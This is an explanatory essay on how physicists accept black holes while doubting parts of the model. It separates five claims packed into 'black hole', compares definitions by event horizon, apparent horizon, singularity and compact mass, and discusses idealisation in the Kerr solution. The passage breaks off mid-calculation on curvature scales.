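# How scientists can accept black holes while treating the model as provisional

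## The black hole of theory and the objects astronomers observe

A black hole is a region of space where gravity is so strong that nothing that enters it, not even light, can get out. The idea comes from general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein published in 1915. Astronomers use the same name for objects they have found in the sky. Some are the remains of dead stars and have a few to tens of times the mass of the Sun. Others sit at the centres of galaxies and have millions or billions of times the Sun's mass.

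Hardly any physicist doubts that the objects astronomers call black holes exist. But general relativity also predicts that a black hole contains a singularity, where the theory's description of space and time breaks down, and many physicists do not believe that prediction. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) asked people at a 2024 black hole conference what happens to matter that falls in, and 29 per cent chose the singularity. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), which covered a larger and more mixed group, 40.5 per cent did. Both questions assumed that black holes exist.

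The papers from that same 2024 conference show both attitudes. In their preface to *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024*, Buoninfante, Carballo-Rubio and colleagues (2024) write of black holes that "their interior holds the failure of the underlying theory". In a later chapter, the astrophysicist Paul Tiede credits the first detection of gravitational waves with confirming that black holes exist. Scientists can trust the theory about black holes even if it fails inside them, largely because "there is a black hole there" can mean any of several things, some of which are much safer to claim than others.

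### Gravity as curved spacetime

In Isaac Newton's physics, gravity is a force that masses exert on one another across space. Einstein replaced this force with the geometry of spacetime, a four-dimensional whole made up of space and time, which mass and energy curve. A body that nothing pushes follows the straightest path the curvature allows, and near the Sun the Earth's straightest path winds around the Sun. Light follows such paths too, so a heavy body bends the light that passes it. Clocks run slower near a heavy body than far from one. For planets and ordinary stars the two theories give almost the same answers, and the differences grow large only where a lot of mass sits in a small space. Einstein's theory also differs from Newton's in that spacetime can be curved where there is no matter, and the standard mathematical models of a black hole contain no matter anywhere.

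### Escape speed and the Schwarzschild radius

A stone thrown upwards from the Earth falls back unless it starts at about 11 kilometres a second, the Earth's escape speed. To find the escape speed for any round body, set the stone's energy of motion equal to the energy it needs to climb away for good:

½mv² = GMm/r, which gives v = √(2GM/r).

Here M is the mass of the body, r its radius, m the mass of the stone (which cancels) and G Newton's constant of gravity. Squeeze the same mass into a smaller ball and the escape speed rises. At some radius it reaches the speed of light, c. Putting v = c and solving for r gives

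r = 2GM/c².

Physicists call this the Schwarzschild radius, after Karl Schwarzschild, who found the first exact solution of Einstein's equations within two months of their publication. For the Sun, with a mass of 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms, it is 2 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (1.99 × 10³⁰) / (3.00 × 10⁸)², or about 2,950 metres. The Sun's actual radius is almost 700,000 kilometres, far too large for it to be a black hole. The Earth's Schwarzschild radius is a little under a centimetre.

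The Schwarzschild radius is proportional to mass, at about 2.95 kilometres for each solar mass. Sagittarius A*, an object at the centre of the Milky Way, is about 27,000 light-years away. Abuter, Aimar and colleagues (2021), in *Mass distribution in the Galactic Center based on interferometric astrometry*, measured its mass at 4.297 million Suns. Its Schwarzschild radius is therefore about 4.297 million × 2.95 kilometres, or 12.7 million kilometres. This is roughly eighteen times the radius of the Sun and would fit easily inside Mercury's orbit.

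A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, and volume grows as the cube of the radius, so heavier black holes are less dense on average. Celotti, Miller and Sciama write in *Astrophysical evidence for the existence of black holes* that a black hole of one solar mass would have about forty times the density of an atomic nucleus, while one of a hundred million solar masses would have about the density of water. A very large black hole could therefore form without matter first reaching any exotic state.

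The derivation above is Newtonian, and it gives the right radius somewhat by accident. John Michell in 1784 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 had already used similar reasoning to suggest that some stars might be too heavy for their light to escape. A rocket with enough fuel could still climb slowly away from such a star, because escape speed applies only to objects that coast. In general relativity, no engine could get a rocket out from inside the Schwarzschild radius. The collapsed body cannot hold itself up there either, because staying still would require moving faster than light, so its matter must keep falling inwards.

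### Horizon, singularity and the Kerr solution

The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can reach a distant observer, however long that observer waits. For a non-rotating black hole, it lies at the Schwarzschild radius. It is not a solid surface. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), an astronaut falling through it would notice nothing special. A friend watching from far away would see the astronaut's signals arrive further and further apart and grow redder and fainter, and would never receive one sent from the horizon itself. Because the definition covers all future time, the horizon's location depends on everything that will happen later, including what falls in tomorrow. Curiel points out in *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole* that physicists have no single agreed definition of a black hole, and this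 dependence on the future is one reason why.

A singularity is a breakdown of spacetime in general relativity. It is usually defined by paths through spacetime that end after a finite time, as measured by a traveller's own watch, and that the theory cannot continue, though people often picture it as a point of infinite density. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that, under broad conditions, a collapse that has gone far enough must produce such paths. Until then, many physicists had hoped that singularities appeared only because the calculations assumed a perfectly round star.

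Penrose's proof derives the singularity from general relativity and certain assumptions, among them that energy is never negative, but it does not show that nature obeys the theory under such extreme conditions. Many physicists read the singularity as a sign that the theory is being applied outside its domain of validity, the range of conditions in which its predictions are reliable. There are precedents, such as Newton's theory of gravity, which gives an infinite result at the exact position of a point mass. Nobody thinks that infinity is physically real. Other physicists see no contradiction in a path that ends, and accept the prediction.

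The Kerr solution, which Roy Kerr found in 1963, is the exact solution of Einstein's equations for an isolated, unchanging, rotating black hole. The black hole's mass and spin describe it completely. (Theory allows a third property, electric charge, but astronomers expect it to be negligible in real objects.) According to the theory, once the black hole has settled down, no other trace of the star that collapsed remains outside it. The Kerr solution is easy to test because once astronomers have measured the mass and spin, they have nothing left to adjust. It is also a deliberate simplification, since no real black hole is alone in the universe and many have hot gas swirling round them.

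### What astronomers have in hand

Michell also described how to look for a body that gives off no light. In a passage that Celotti and colleagues quote, he wrote that if bright bodies revolve around it, astronomers might "infer the existence of the central ones with some degree of probability". Tracking such orbits is still the most direct method. In 2021, the star S29 came within about 100 Earth–Sun distances of Sagittarius A*, moving at about 8,700 kilometres a second. Abuter and colleagues found that the central mass lies within that distance.

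In *Ultracompact*, the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics (MPE) reported that flares of bright gas circling close to Sagittarius A* put its whole mass within about nine gravitational radii, or four and a half Schwarzschild radii. Radio astronomers have images of Sagittarius A* and of a far heavier object in the galaxy M87, each with a dark centre inside a bright ring. Ground-based detectors have picked up gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime, from pairs of dark objects spiralling together and merging. Researchers depend heavily on simulations that use general relativity when they interpret the images and waves, but they need much less theory to calculate a mass from an orbit.

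A candidate is an object that has fit the description of a black hole in every test so far. A mimicker is a hypothetical object that has no horizon but would look nearly the same as a black hole from outside.

### Five claims in one phrase

Somebody who says that there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way may mean any or all of the following.

1. Dark, compact masses exist at known places in the sky.
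2. The spacetime outside them matches the Kerr solution within measured accuracy.
3. They have no surface, and light from inside a certain radius does not get out for as long as anyone could observe.
4. They have an exact event horizon, so that light never gets out.
5. They contain a singularity.

Claim 1 would be false of Sagittarius A* if its mass were spread thinly, for example across a swarm of dim stars. Spread-out mass would make the long axis of a star's orbit rotate slowly backwards. Abd El Dayem, Abuter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving constraints on the extended mass distribution in the Galactic Center*, looked for this effect in the orbits of S2 and several other stars. They found that the spread-out mass inside S2's orbit is at most about 1,200 solar masses, or about 0.03 per cent of the total.

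An orbit, image or gravitational wave that departed from the Kerr prediction would count against claim 2, unless nearby gas or stars could explain the departure. The orbit of S2 again offers a test. General relativity predicts that its long axis turns forwards by 12.1 arcminutes, a fifth of a degree, on each circuit. Abd El Dayem and colleagues fitted the size of this effect on a scale where 0 is Newton's prediction and 1 is Einstein's, and got 1.135 ± 0.110. This result is good evidence for curved spacetime round a compact mass, but only partial evidence for Kerr, because the effect of the object's spin on S2 would be at least fifty times smaller, too small for present instruments to detect.

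A glow from infalling gas hitting a solid surface would refute claim 3, as would a signal that went in and bounced back out. Infalling gas would carry its heat across a horizon, but would have to release it if it landed on a surface.

The difference between claims 3 and 4 is large. If an object trapped light for a trillion times the present age of the universe and then let it leak away, claim 3 would be true of it and claim 4 false, but no astronomer could ever tell. This case is not far-fetched, because Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes slowly radiate their energy away, and physicists still disagree about what, if anything, comes out in the end.

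Claim 5 would be false if the paths that general relativity says end deep inside a black hole actually continued. Matter might settle into an extremely dense state or rebound. If claim 4 is true, nobody outside could observe this, so the case against the singularity has to come mostly from theory.

### Doubting the singularity while keeping the object

A person can consistently reject claim 5 and keep claim 1, because astronomers can calculate the central mass from the orbit of the star S2. S2 takes about 16 years to go round Sagittarius A*, on an ellipse whose half-length is about 1,035 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Under Newton's form of Kepler's third law, the cube of that half-length, in Earth-Sun distances, divided by the square of the period in years gives a central mass of about 4.3 million Suns. The calculation doesn't assume a singularity, a horizon or general relativity.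 A proof that singularities are impossible would therefore change neither S2's orbit nor the mass needed to explain it.

General relativity does tie the claims together. Given Penrose's theorem, anyone who accepts the collapse and denies the singularity has to give up either an assumption of the proof or the theory itself. But most doubters give up the theory's accuracy where curvature becomes extreme, deep inside the object, whereas S2 never comes closer than about 1,400 Schwarzschild radii. The other four claims do depend on claim 1, because without its compact mass they would have nothing to describe.

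Physicists who work on alternatives to black holes make similar distinctions. Masi (2026), in *G(2) Glueball Boson Stars as Restricted Kerr Mimickers in the Thomas–Fermi Limit*, separates "three progressively stronger questions" that Mariafelicia De Laurentis and Paolo Pani posed in the volume of Buoninfante and colleagues. The first is whether there are compact objects other than black holes and neutron stars (the small, dense remnants that some dying stars leave behind). The second is whether every black hole candidate matches the Kerr solution, and the third is whether classical black holes exist at all. The second question concerns claim 2. The third combines the absence of a surface, the exact horizon and the singularity, which the five claims treat separately.

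Masi's own proposal is that some or all candidates are balls of dark matter. It aims to keep a Kerr-like exterior but replaces the horizon and singularity with a core of material. So far the match is rough. The most compact stable version has its surface at about one and a half Schwarzschild radii. In a calculation that leaves out rotation, it would vibrate when disturbed at a frequency 24 per cent higher than that of a black hole of the same mass. Even if the idea fails, it shows that someone can doubt claims 3, 4 and 5 while relying on claim 1, since the balls of dark matter are meant to explain the dark, compact masses.

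## What physicists mean by a black hole

Physicists disagree about which of the five claims are part of the meaning of "black hole" and which are discoveries about black holes. Erik Curiel, a philosopher of physics, noticed that researchers from different fields kept disagreeing on points that should have been elementary, and traced this to unstated definitions. For a study published in 2019, Curiel asked physicists, without warning, what a black hole is. They included theorists and experimenters, some just starting out and others eminent. The question puzzled many of them, and their answers varied widely.

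Robert Wald, who works on general relativity, had no idea why the definition of a black hole should be controversial. He said the event horizon gives a precise definition for an ideal case, as definitions do elsewhere in physics. Carlo Rovelli, who works on quantum gravity, called this "probably a very useless definition", because nobody can compute the future of a real black hole. Rovelli now uses the term for the objects that astronomers see, such as Sagittarius A*. The astrophysicist Ramesh Narayan defined a black hole as a compact body of more than four solar masses, since he said physicists have shown that such a body can be nothing else. Don Marolf, a theorist, accepted any object that acts approximately like a black hole for some finite time. Bill Unruh, another theorist, required a region that cannot communicate with the outside for a long time, with the length depending on his interests.

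Wald's answer requires claim 4, the exact event horizon. Marolf and Unruh need only something like claim 3, and Narayan starts from claim 1 and adds an inference. None of the five mentions a singularity. Curiel also drew up a rough guide to the ideas that researchers in each field rely on:

| Field | Core ideas |
|---|---|
| Astrophysics | A compact object; a region of no escape; an engine of enormous power |
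| Classical relativity | An event horizon; an apparent horizon; other quasi-local horizons |
| Mathematical relativity | An apparent horizon; a singularity |
| Semi-classical gravity (quantum matter in Einstein's spacetime) | As in classical relativity; also a thermodynamic system of maximal entropy |
| Quantum gravity | A particular excitation of a quantum field; a maximal-entropy mixture of states; or no good definition |
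| Analogue gravity (laboratory systems, such as fluids, that imitate horizons) | A region of no escape for a finite time, or for low-energy waves only |

### The event horizon and tomorrow's matter

The event horizon gives "no escape" an exact meaning. Its location doesn't depend on who is looking or how they divide spacetime into moments. Physicists have also proved theorems about it, including Stephen Hawking's result that its area can never shrink as long as matter behaves as it does in classical physics. However, the horizon's location depends on later events.

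Suppose a spherical shell of matter will fall into a non-rotating black hole tomorrow. Today, somebody sends a flash of light outwards from a point just outside the Schwarzschild radius. Without the shell, the flash would move away, very slowly at first, and escape. But it is still close by when the shell arrives and adds its mass to the black hole, which increases the Schwarzschild radius. If the flash is then inside the new radius, it will never get out. The point it started from was therefore already inside the event horizon when the flash left it.

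If no shell were on its way to an identical black hole, the same flash from the same point would escape, so that point would be outside the horizon. A spherical shell exerts no gravity on anything inside it, so no measurement made near the black hole today could tell the two cases apart. Physicists therefore call the event horizon "teleological." Ashtekar (2026) explains in *Surprises in Gravitational Physics* that the word means only that nobody can locate the horizon without knowing the complete future, not that the horizon has a purpose or predicts anything.

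An event horizon can start to form before there is a black hole. *Black holes and black hole thermodynamics without event horizons* (Nielsen, 2008) describes an observer at the centre of a hollow, collapsing shell who sends out flashes of light. Early flashes pass through the shell and escape. One flash meets the shell just as it shrinks through its Schwarzschild radius, and neither that flash nor any later one escapes. The path of that flash is part of the event horizon, so the horizon starts at the centre, in flat, empty space, and spreads at the speed of light towards the incoming shell.

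Ashtekar tells non-expert readers that an event horizon may have formed in their room in the last few minutes, ahead of a collapse in our galaxy a million years from now. A million years is too long a lead time. In Nielsen's example, the lead time is how long light takes to travel the Schwarzschild radius, which is about ten microseconds for a shell of one solar mass and about four months for a shell with the mass of the whole Milky Way, roughly a trillion Suns. Still, no local measurement could rule out such a horizon.

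For a black hole that already exists, the effect of tomorrow's matter is easy to calculate. Booth and Martin (2010), in *On the proximity of black hole horizons*, use an exact solution of Einstein's equations in which shells of radiation fall into a round black hole. In that solution, the radius r of an outgoing flash changes at the rate

dr/dv = (c/2)(1 − R/r),

where R is the Schwarzschild radius and v is time as counted by light signals falling in from far away. Very close to R, the gap s = r − R obeys

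ds/dv ≈ (c/2R) s,

which means that the gap grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 in each interval of 2R/c. For a non-rotating black hole with the mass of Sagittarius A*, this interval is about 85 seconds, so the gap grows tenfold every three and a quarter minutes.

Suppose a shell of one solar mass falls into a black hole and increases its Schwarzschild radius by 2.95 kilometres. Running the equation backwards from that moment shows where the event horizon was earlier. An hour before the shell arrived, the horizon was about 10⁻¹⁵ metres outside the old radius, roughly the size of a proton. A day before, the gap was about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰ metres. Nobody could measure such a gap, and it is doubtful that a length so small has any physical meaning.

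Booth and Martin prove that when a black hole of this kind is changing slowly, its event horizon and apparent horizon lie arbitrarily close together. Ashtekar and Krishnan (2025), however, consider a star that collapses and a second infall a billion years later. In *Quasi-Local Black Hole Horizons*, they argue that if the second mass is large, the event horizon between the two events lies quite far from the surface that astronomers would sensibly treat as the boundary. The equation above gives little support for this, at least if time is counted in the same way. Even if the second infall doubles the mass, the gap is large only shortly before the matter arrives, and the two surfaces are indistinguishable for nearly all of the billion years.

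Nielsen concludes that black holes, if defined by their event horizons, technically cannot be verified by experiment. The definition also assumes that spacetime becomes flat far away, so that light has somewhere to escape to. According to *Quasi-local black hole horizons* (2013), the formal definition therefore does not apply to a universe like ours.

### Apparent horizons and the slicing of spacetime

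Physicists who want a boundary they can find without knowing the future usually use the apparent horizon. If lamps covering a sphere all flash at once, one front of light normally travels outwards and grows in area, while another travels inwards and shrinks. Where gravity is strong enough, both fronts shrink, and the sphere is then a "trapped surface", an idea Roger Penrose introduced for the singularity theorem. An apparent horizon is the limiting case, a surface from which the outgoing front initially neither grows nor shrinks.

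An apparent horizon changes when matter reaches it. If a shell of matter will arrive tomorrow, the apparent horizon stays at the old Schwarzschild radius until the shell crosses it. Computer simulations of merging black holes build up spacetime moment by moment, so apparent horizons are much more practical for them than event horizons. A programmer can find apparent horizons during a run but can locate the event horizon only after the run has finished. Ashtekar notes that researchers use apparent horizons and close relatives, together called quasi-local horizons, to calculate the masses and spins in their catalogues of gravitational-wave signals. Visser (2014), in *Physical observability of horizons*, argues that event horizons are the wrong tool for defining astrophysical black holes, because observers in a finite region can detect an apparent horizon but in general cannot detect an event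 horizon.

The weakness of this test is that the lamps must "all flash at once", and relativity has no single correct way to say which distant events happen at the same time. To describe space at one moment, a physicist has to slice four-dimensional spacetime into a stack of three-dimensional instants, and the theory allows many ways of doing so. If the slices are tilted, lamps on the north side of the sphere flash a little before those on the south side. The light fronts are then different, and a surface that passed the test may no longer lie within a single instant, while some other surface may pass instead.

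*Non-symmetric trapped surfaces in the Schwarzschild and Vaidya spacetimes* describes slices of an ordinary Schwarzschild black hole, constructed by Wald and Vivek Iyer, that come arbitrarily close to the singularity yet contain no trapped surface. Each slice reaches far into the interior in some directions and lags behind in others, so no complete trapped sphere fits inside it. If a black hole were defined by the apparent horizon on a slice, the simplest black hole in the theory would not count as one when sliced this way.

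According to *Event and Apparent Horizon Finders for 3+1 Numerical Relativity*, such cases seem to be rare in practice. Faraoni, Ellis and colleagues (2016) show in *Foliation dependence of black hole apparent horizons in spherical symmetry* that if the spacetime and the slices are both spherically symmetric, all slicings put the apparent horizon in the same place, though its temperature can still depend on the slicing. Real mergers are far from spherical. In their violent phase, several quasi-local horizons can intersect, and simulations with different slicings may pick out different ones.

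Ashtekar and Krishnan consider two possibilities. Mathematicians may yet find a rule that selects one surface as the true boundary, or the boundary of a changing black hole may be slightly fuzzy by nature. They recall that the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar used to ask mathematical relativists whether the surface of a black hole is paper thin. A star's surface is not paper thin, but astronomers can still predict how stars behave. As a black hole settles down, the candidate surfaces converge, and the mass and spin calculated from them no longer depend on which surface is chosen.

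An apparent horizon is also a weaker condition than an event horizon. It marks where light is failing to spread outwards now, but Curiel points out that this does not guarantee that whatever goes in can never come out.

### Singularities and compact masses

Some mathematicians build the singularity into the definition of a black hole. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau told Curiel that a black hole is a natural singularity of Einstein's equation, shielded by a horizon. This fits the way mathematicians work, which is to specify the state of space at one moment and work out what follows from the equations. Penrose's theorem shows that a trapped surface, together with a few assumptions about matter and spacetime, implies a singularity. Booth points out in *Black hole boundaries* that an event horizon alone does not. Outside the cases that the theorems cover, mathematicians usually have to solve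 the equations to find out whether a starting state will lead to a horizon or a singularity, and they can seldom do that.

Some physicists expect quantum effects to remove the singularity. If they are right, a definition that requires a singularity implies that there are no black holes, whatever astronomers have found at the centre of the Milky Way. Francesca Vidotto, who works on quantum gravity, told Curiel that she would not define a black hole this way because she regards the singularity as an artefact of general relativity's limits.

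Astronomers need a definition they can apply with a telescope. They usually call an object a black hole if it is so compact that relativistic effects are large and if it is too heavy to be a neutron star, which cannot exceed about three solar masses. Narayan's figure of four solar masses leaves a margin. The definition must include compactness because a galaxy also has far more than three solar masses. Astronomers can measure both properties without knowing the universe's entire future.

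This definition picks out the right objects only if nothing else can be so heavy and so small. A "naked" singularity, which has no horizon, would meet both conditions, and so would a sufficiently massive and compact version of Masi's balls of dark matter. Narayan's remark that such an object must be a black hole is therefore a physical argument that could turn out to be wrong. The definition also leaves out black holes lighter than the limit, which general relativity allows.

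### Whether the definitions conflict

In 2023 the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Dennis Lehmkuhl asked whether all this should worry anyone who believes in black holes. They set out six ways to react:

- A common core exists, a set of conditions that all black holes and only black holes meet, and physicists have not yet found it.
- The definitions resemble members of a family, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense. Any two have something in common, but no feature runs through them all.
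- "Black hole" is a cluster concept. An object qualifies by meeting enough conditions on a list, so two black holes might qualify in entirely different ways.
- Each definition gives a valid perspective on the same thing.
- The definitions have so little in common that there is nothing definite to believe in.
- Different definitions suit different purposes, and the variety is useful. This is Curiel's view.

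The choice between definitions depends on how they are related, and Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl find two kinds of connection. One is restricted equivalence, where two definitions agree completely under special conditions. For example, the event horizon and the apparent horizon are the same surface in an unchanging Schwarzschild black hole, but they no longer coincide when something falls in.

The other is reliable proxyhood, in which meeting one definition is good evidence that an object meets another, even if the two pick out different regions. For example, if spacetime is flat far away, has an event horizon, and contains no negative energy in the relevant sense, any apparent horizon lies inside the event horizon. A programmer who finds an apparent horizon then knows that an event horizon surrounds it. Astronomers rely on a looser proxy when they treat the enormous power of an active galactic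 nucleus, the bright centre of some galaxies, as a sign of gas falling towards a massive Kerr black hole. That proxy would weaken if somebody built a successful model of gas falling onto a mimicker. It also works in only one direction, since a black hole with nothing falling into it gives off practically no power.

Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl trace most of these connections to the exact solutions, Schwarzschild and Kerr. Physicists first understood black holes in that ideal setting, where many of the definitions agree, and then extended the idea in different directions to messier cases. This account explains why there are several definitions, and it counts against the view that there is nothing definite to believe in. Their contrast with dark matter also counts against that view. The proposed masses of dark matter particles vary over many orders of magnitude, whereas astronomers' estimates of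 black hole masses are consistent. Doboszewski and Lehmkuhl do not choose among the remaining options.

This argument has a gap, because no real black hole is exactly Schwarzschild or Kerr. Definitions that agree in the ideal case could in principle disagree badly as soon as a speck of dust fell in. Booth and Martin's result and the calculation for the infalling shell partly fill this gap. For round black holes that change slowly, the two horizons differ by far too little to matter.

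### A black hole without a singularity

The definitions are harder to apply to an object that most physicists would call a black hole but that lacks a singularity. Suppose that quantum effects stop the collapse deep inside and leave a dense but finite core. Whether the object counts as a black hole then depends on the definition and on what eventually happens to the trapped light.

| Definition | Finite core, light never gets out | Finite core, light eventually gets out |
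|---|---|---|
| Event horizon | Black hole | Not a black hole |
| Apparent horizon | Black hole | Black hole, until the trapping ends |
| Singularity | Not a black hole | Not a black hole |
| Compact mass above the neutron-star limit | Black hole | Black hole, while it is heavy enough |
| No escape for a long time (Unruh) | Black hole | Black hole |

Many quantum-gravity researchers take the right-hand column seriously. Ashtekar writes that if quantum gravity removes the singularity, as it does in one approach, loop quantum gravity, then what forms in the collapse and later evaporates is a quasi-local horizon. Petr Hájíček pointed out in 1987 that changing spacetime only in a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across around the singularity can remove the event horizon. If the altered region lets light out at the very end, the light was never trapped for good, so there was never an event horizon.

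Doubt about claim 5 can therefore be a reason to doubt claim 4, but not necessarily the first three. A physicist who uses "black hole" to mean an object with an event horizon could truthfully deny that black holes exist, even if an astronomer who uses it to mean a compact dark mass can point to one. When Hawking said in 2014 that there are no black holes, he was denying event horizons. Visser quotes his statement in the volume of Buoninfante and colleagues.

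A proxy is reliable only under certain conditions. An apparent horizon, for example, is good evidence of an event horizon only if energy is never negative in the relevant sense, and physicists expect Hawking radiation to violate this condition.

### One ideal definition or many working ones

Wald answers that physics always works with ideal cases. No gas is perfectly ideal, yet chemists do not conclude that they lack a definition of one. Booth defends the event horizon in a similar way. A physicist can replace infinity with imagined observers who are far from the black hole and willing to wait a long but finite time. Astronomers on Earth already meet this description well enough for Sagittarius A*, and Narayan told Curiel that they are infinitely far away for all practical purposes.

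Curiel accepts that the event horizon depends on the future and calls the definition "an elegant and powerful idealization", but argues that somebody still has to say what it takes for a real object to act approximately like the ideal one. The answer depends on the problem. A person studying thermodynamics needs a horizon with an area that behaves like entropy. A person simulating a merger needs one that a computer can find without data about the future, and an astronomer needs a mass and a size. Curiel lists eighteen properties that a physicist might want, and no definition implies them all. Curiel advises deciding which properties the problem requires, then checking which definitions imply them. If none does, either physicists need a new definition or the requirements contradict one another.

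Wald is surely right about a quiet black hole and an observer with a finite lifetime, since the error in the ideal case is smaller than a proton even an hour before an object with the Sun's mass falls in. But for evaporation, the open question is whether an event horizon exists at all, and a physicist who assumes one at the outset presupposes the answer.

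## Why an incomplete model can be trusted in part

No real object is exactly a Kerr black hole. Physicists use the Kerr solution anyway, because they can estimate how much each false assumption affects a particular result. Outside the horizon, the errors are mostly tiny. Deep inside it, or over extremely long times, the solution may be completely wrong.

### Idealisation, approximation and error

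In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Michael Weisberg (2007) describes idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into a theory, which distinguishes it from error. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows that the air is there, whereas Einstein mistakenly believed his 1917 assumption that the universe as a whole stays the same size. But a deliberate falsehood can do as much damage as an accidental one if nobody checks how it affects the result.

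Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two things that physicists often run together. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, often imaginary, that resembles the real one in some respects. Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling through a medium that resists it weakly:

dv/dt = g − kv, which gives v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

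Here v is the speed after a time t, g the acceleration due to gravity and k the strength of the drag. Keeping only the first term gives the approximation v = gt. This equation is exactly true of a body falling in a vacuum, which is an idealisation. If k is 0.01 per second, gt is 1 per cent too high after two seconds and 33 per cent too high after a minute, so ignoring drag causes little error in a short fall but a large error in a long one.

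The Kerr solution is an idealisation in that it describes a whole imaginary spacetime, and physicists can rely on some of its properties without relying on the others. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how blocks stack, but not when studying how they float.

Imaginary systems can mislead when physicists reach them by pushing some quantity to an extreme. Norton imagines stretching a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. An infinitely long ellipsoid would be a cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2, so the cylinder gives the wrong ratio for an ellipsoid of any finite length.

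Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that scientists can justify an idealisation by gradually putting the complications back and seeing what changes. Critics objected that nobody can put everything back, because nobody has a complete description of anything. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), Luo and Chua answer that comparing the model with a less idealised one is enough, even if that one also has faults. They also quote the philosopher John Earman's test that an effect is not genuine if removing the idealisations makes it disappear.

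### What the Kerr solution leaves out

The solution assumes an unchanging black hole, alone in empty space, with no quantum effects.

The gas close to Sagittarius A* has a density of roughly a million particles per cubic centimetre. If gas that dense filled everything within ten Schwarzschild radii, its mass would be about 10¹⁹ kilograms, or two parts in 10¹⁸ of the central mass. Gas with so little mass hardly affects the shape of spacetime, so researchers ignore its gravity and model it as moving through Kerr spacetime, even though it largely determines what a telescope detects.

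To allow for change, physicists add a small disturbance to the solution and calculate how it evolves. The black hole oscillates and then settles down. For a non-rotating black hole with the mass of Sagittarius A*, the main oscillation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every four minutes. Infalling gas adds perhaps 10⁻⁸ solar masses a year to Sagittarius A*, and at that rate its mass would take some 400 trillion years to double. Mergers are too violent for this method, so researchers simulate them with Einstein's full equations.

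Physicists treat a system as isolated by assuming that spacetime becomes flat infinitely far away from it, and they use this assumption to define the energy of gravitational waves. Luo and Chua report an argument by Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli that the infinite distance is unnecessary. The quantity that describes the outgoing waves hardly changes when calculated at a large but finite distance, and detectors on Earth are well beyond the distance needed.

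The solution's perfect symmetry is harder to relax. Luo and Chua see no clear way to do it in the strict mathematical sense, by moving a single number gradually from its ideal value to a realistic one. Adding small disturbances relaxes the symmetry partly, but not enough to turn a perfect sphere into a lumpy, collapsing star. Collin Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a related difficulty he calls holistic distortion, where false assumptions are so entangled that nobody can correct them one at a time.

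Physicists have addressed the ideal models' assumption of symmetry by using methods that do not need it. Penrose derived singularities without assuming any symmetry, and in 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed that trapped surfaces can form from starting conditions that contain none. Luo and Chua treat this work as support for the horizons and singularities of the ideal models. It is good evidence that these features do not result from the symmetry assumption. But all these methods use general relativity, so their agreement cannot show that the theory holds under extreme conditions.

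### A black hole in an expanding universe

Modesto and Rattu (2025), in *Do Black Holes Exist?*, argue that the isolation assumption fails badly. They use an exact solution that George McVittie found in 1933 for a spherical mass in an expanding universe, in which some measures of curvature become infinite at the Schwarzschild radius. The infinite terms are proportional to the rate of change of the expansion rate H, so they vanish if H is exactly constant but remain if it changes, however slowly. An isolated black hole would then be as poor a guide to a real one as Norton's cylinder is to the ellipsoid. Modesto and Rattu conclude that our universe cannot contain Schwarzschild black holes, only objects that mimic them and have a singularity where the horizon should be.

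McVittie's solution is itself a strong idealisation. Its matter has the same density everywhere, up to the Schwarzschild radius, and never falls in. Holding the matter up takes a pressure that grows without limit. Modesto and Rattu acknowledge that within four-thirds of the Schwarzschild radius the pressure exceeds the energy density, which breaks a standard condition on matter, and that the solution may be unstable there.

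Their equations also give the path of a flash of light aimed inwards:

dr/dt = c√f (Hr/c − √f), where f = 1 − R/r and R is the Schwarzschild radius.

Very close to R, f is almost zero and the right-hand side is positive, so the flash moves outwards even though it was aimed inwards. Nothing can fall into the singular surface from outside, because the surface lies in the past, like the Big Bang. Nemanja Kaloper, Matthew Kleban and Damien Martin showed in 2010 that if the expansion settles to a constant positive rate, as cosmologists expect it to under dark energy, infalling light in McVittie's solution crosses an ordinary horizon where the curvature is finite.

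A more familiar approach is to put a Schwarzschild black hole in an empty bubble inside an expanding universe. Modesto and Rattu reject this because spacetime would not be "analytic", meaning smooth in the strictest mathematical sense, at the bubble's edge. That is a weak reason, because spacetime isn't analytic at the surface of an idealised star either, and physicists don't treat that as a reason to doubt that stars exist.

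They also made a mistake in estimating the scale. For a solar mass, they put the gap between the singular surface and the horizon at about 10⁻¹¹ metres, around the size of an atom. They took the expansion rate to be 10⁻¹⁸ per metre, but that is roughly its value per second. Dividing the rate by the speed of light to correct the units reduces the gap to about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. They rightly warn that a tiny correction can have a large effect in the mathematics, but their paper gives little reason to doubt that black holes can exist in an expanding universe.

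### How far in general relativity should hold

Physicists expect general relativity to fail where spacetime is very strongly curved. For a non-rotating black hole, a standard measure of curvature is

√48 GM/(c²r³),

in units of one over a length squared. At the horizon r equals 2GM/c², so the curvature there is proportional to 1/M². Heavy black holes have gentle horizons.

| Place | Curvature (per square metre) |
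|---|---|
| Horizon of a black hole of 6.5 billion solar masses, like the one in M87 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Surface of the Earth | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| Horizon of Sagittarius A* | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Horizon of a black hole of ten solar masses | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Surface of a typical neutron star | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Horizon of a black hole of one solar mass | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Quantum-gravity scale | 4 × 10⁶⁹ |

The last figure is one over the square of the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which physicists get by combining the constants of gravity, quantum theory and the speed of light. Setting the formula equal to it for one solar mass gives

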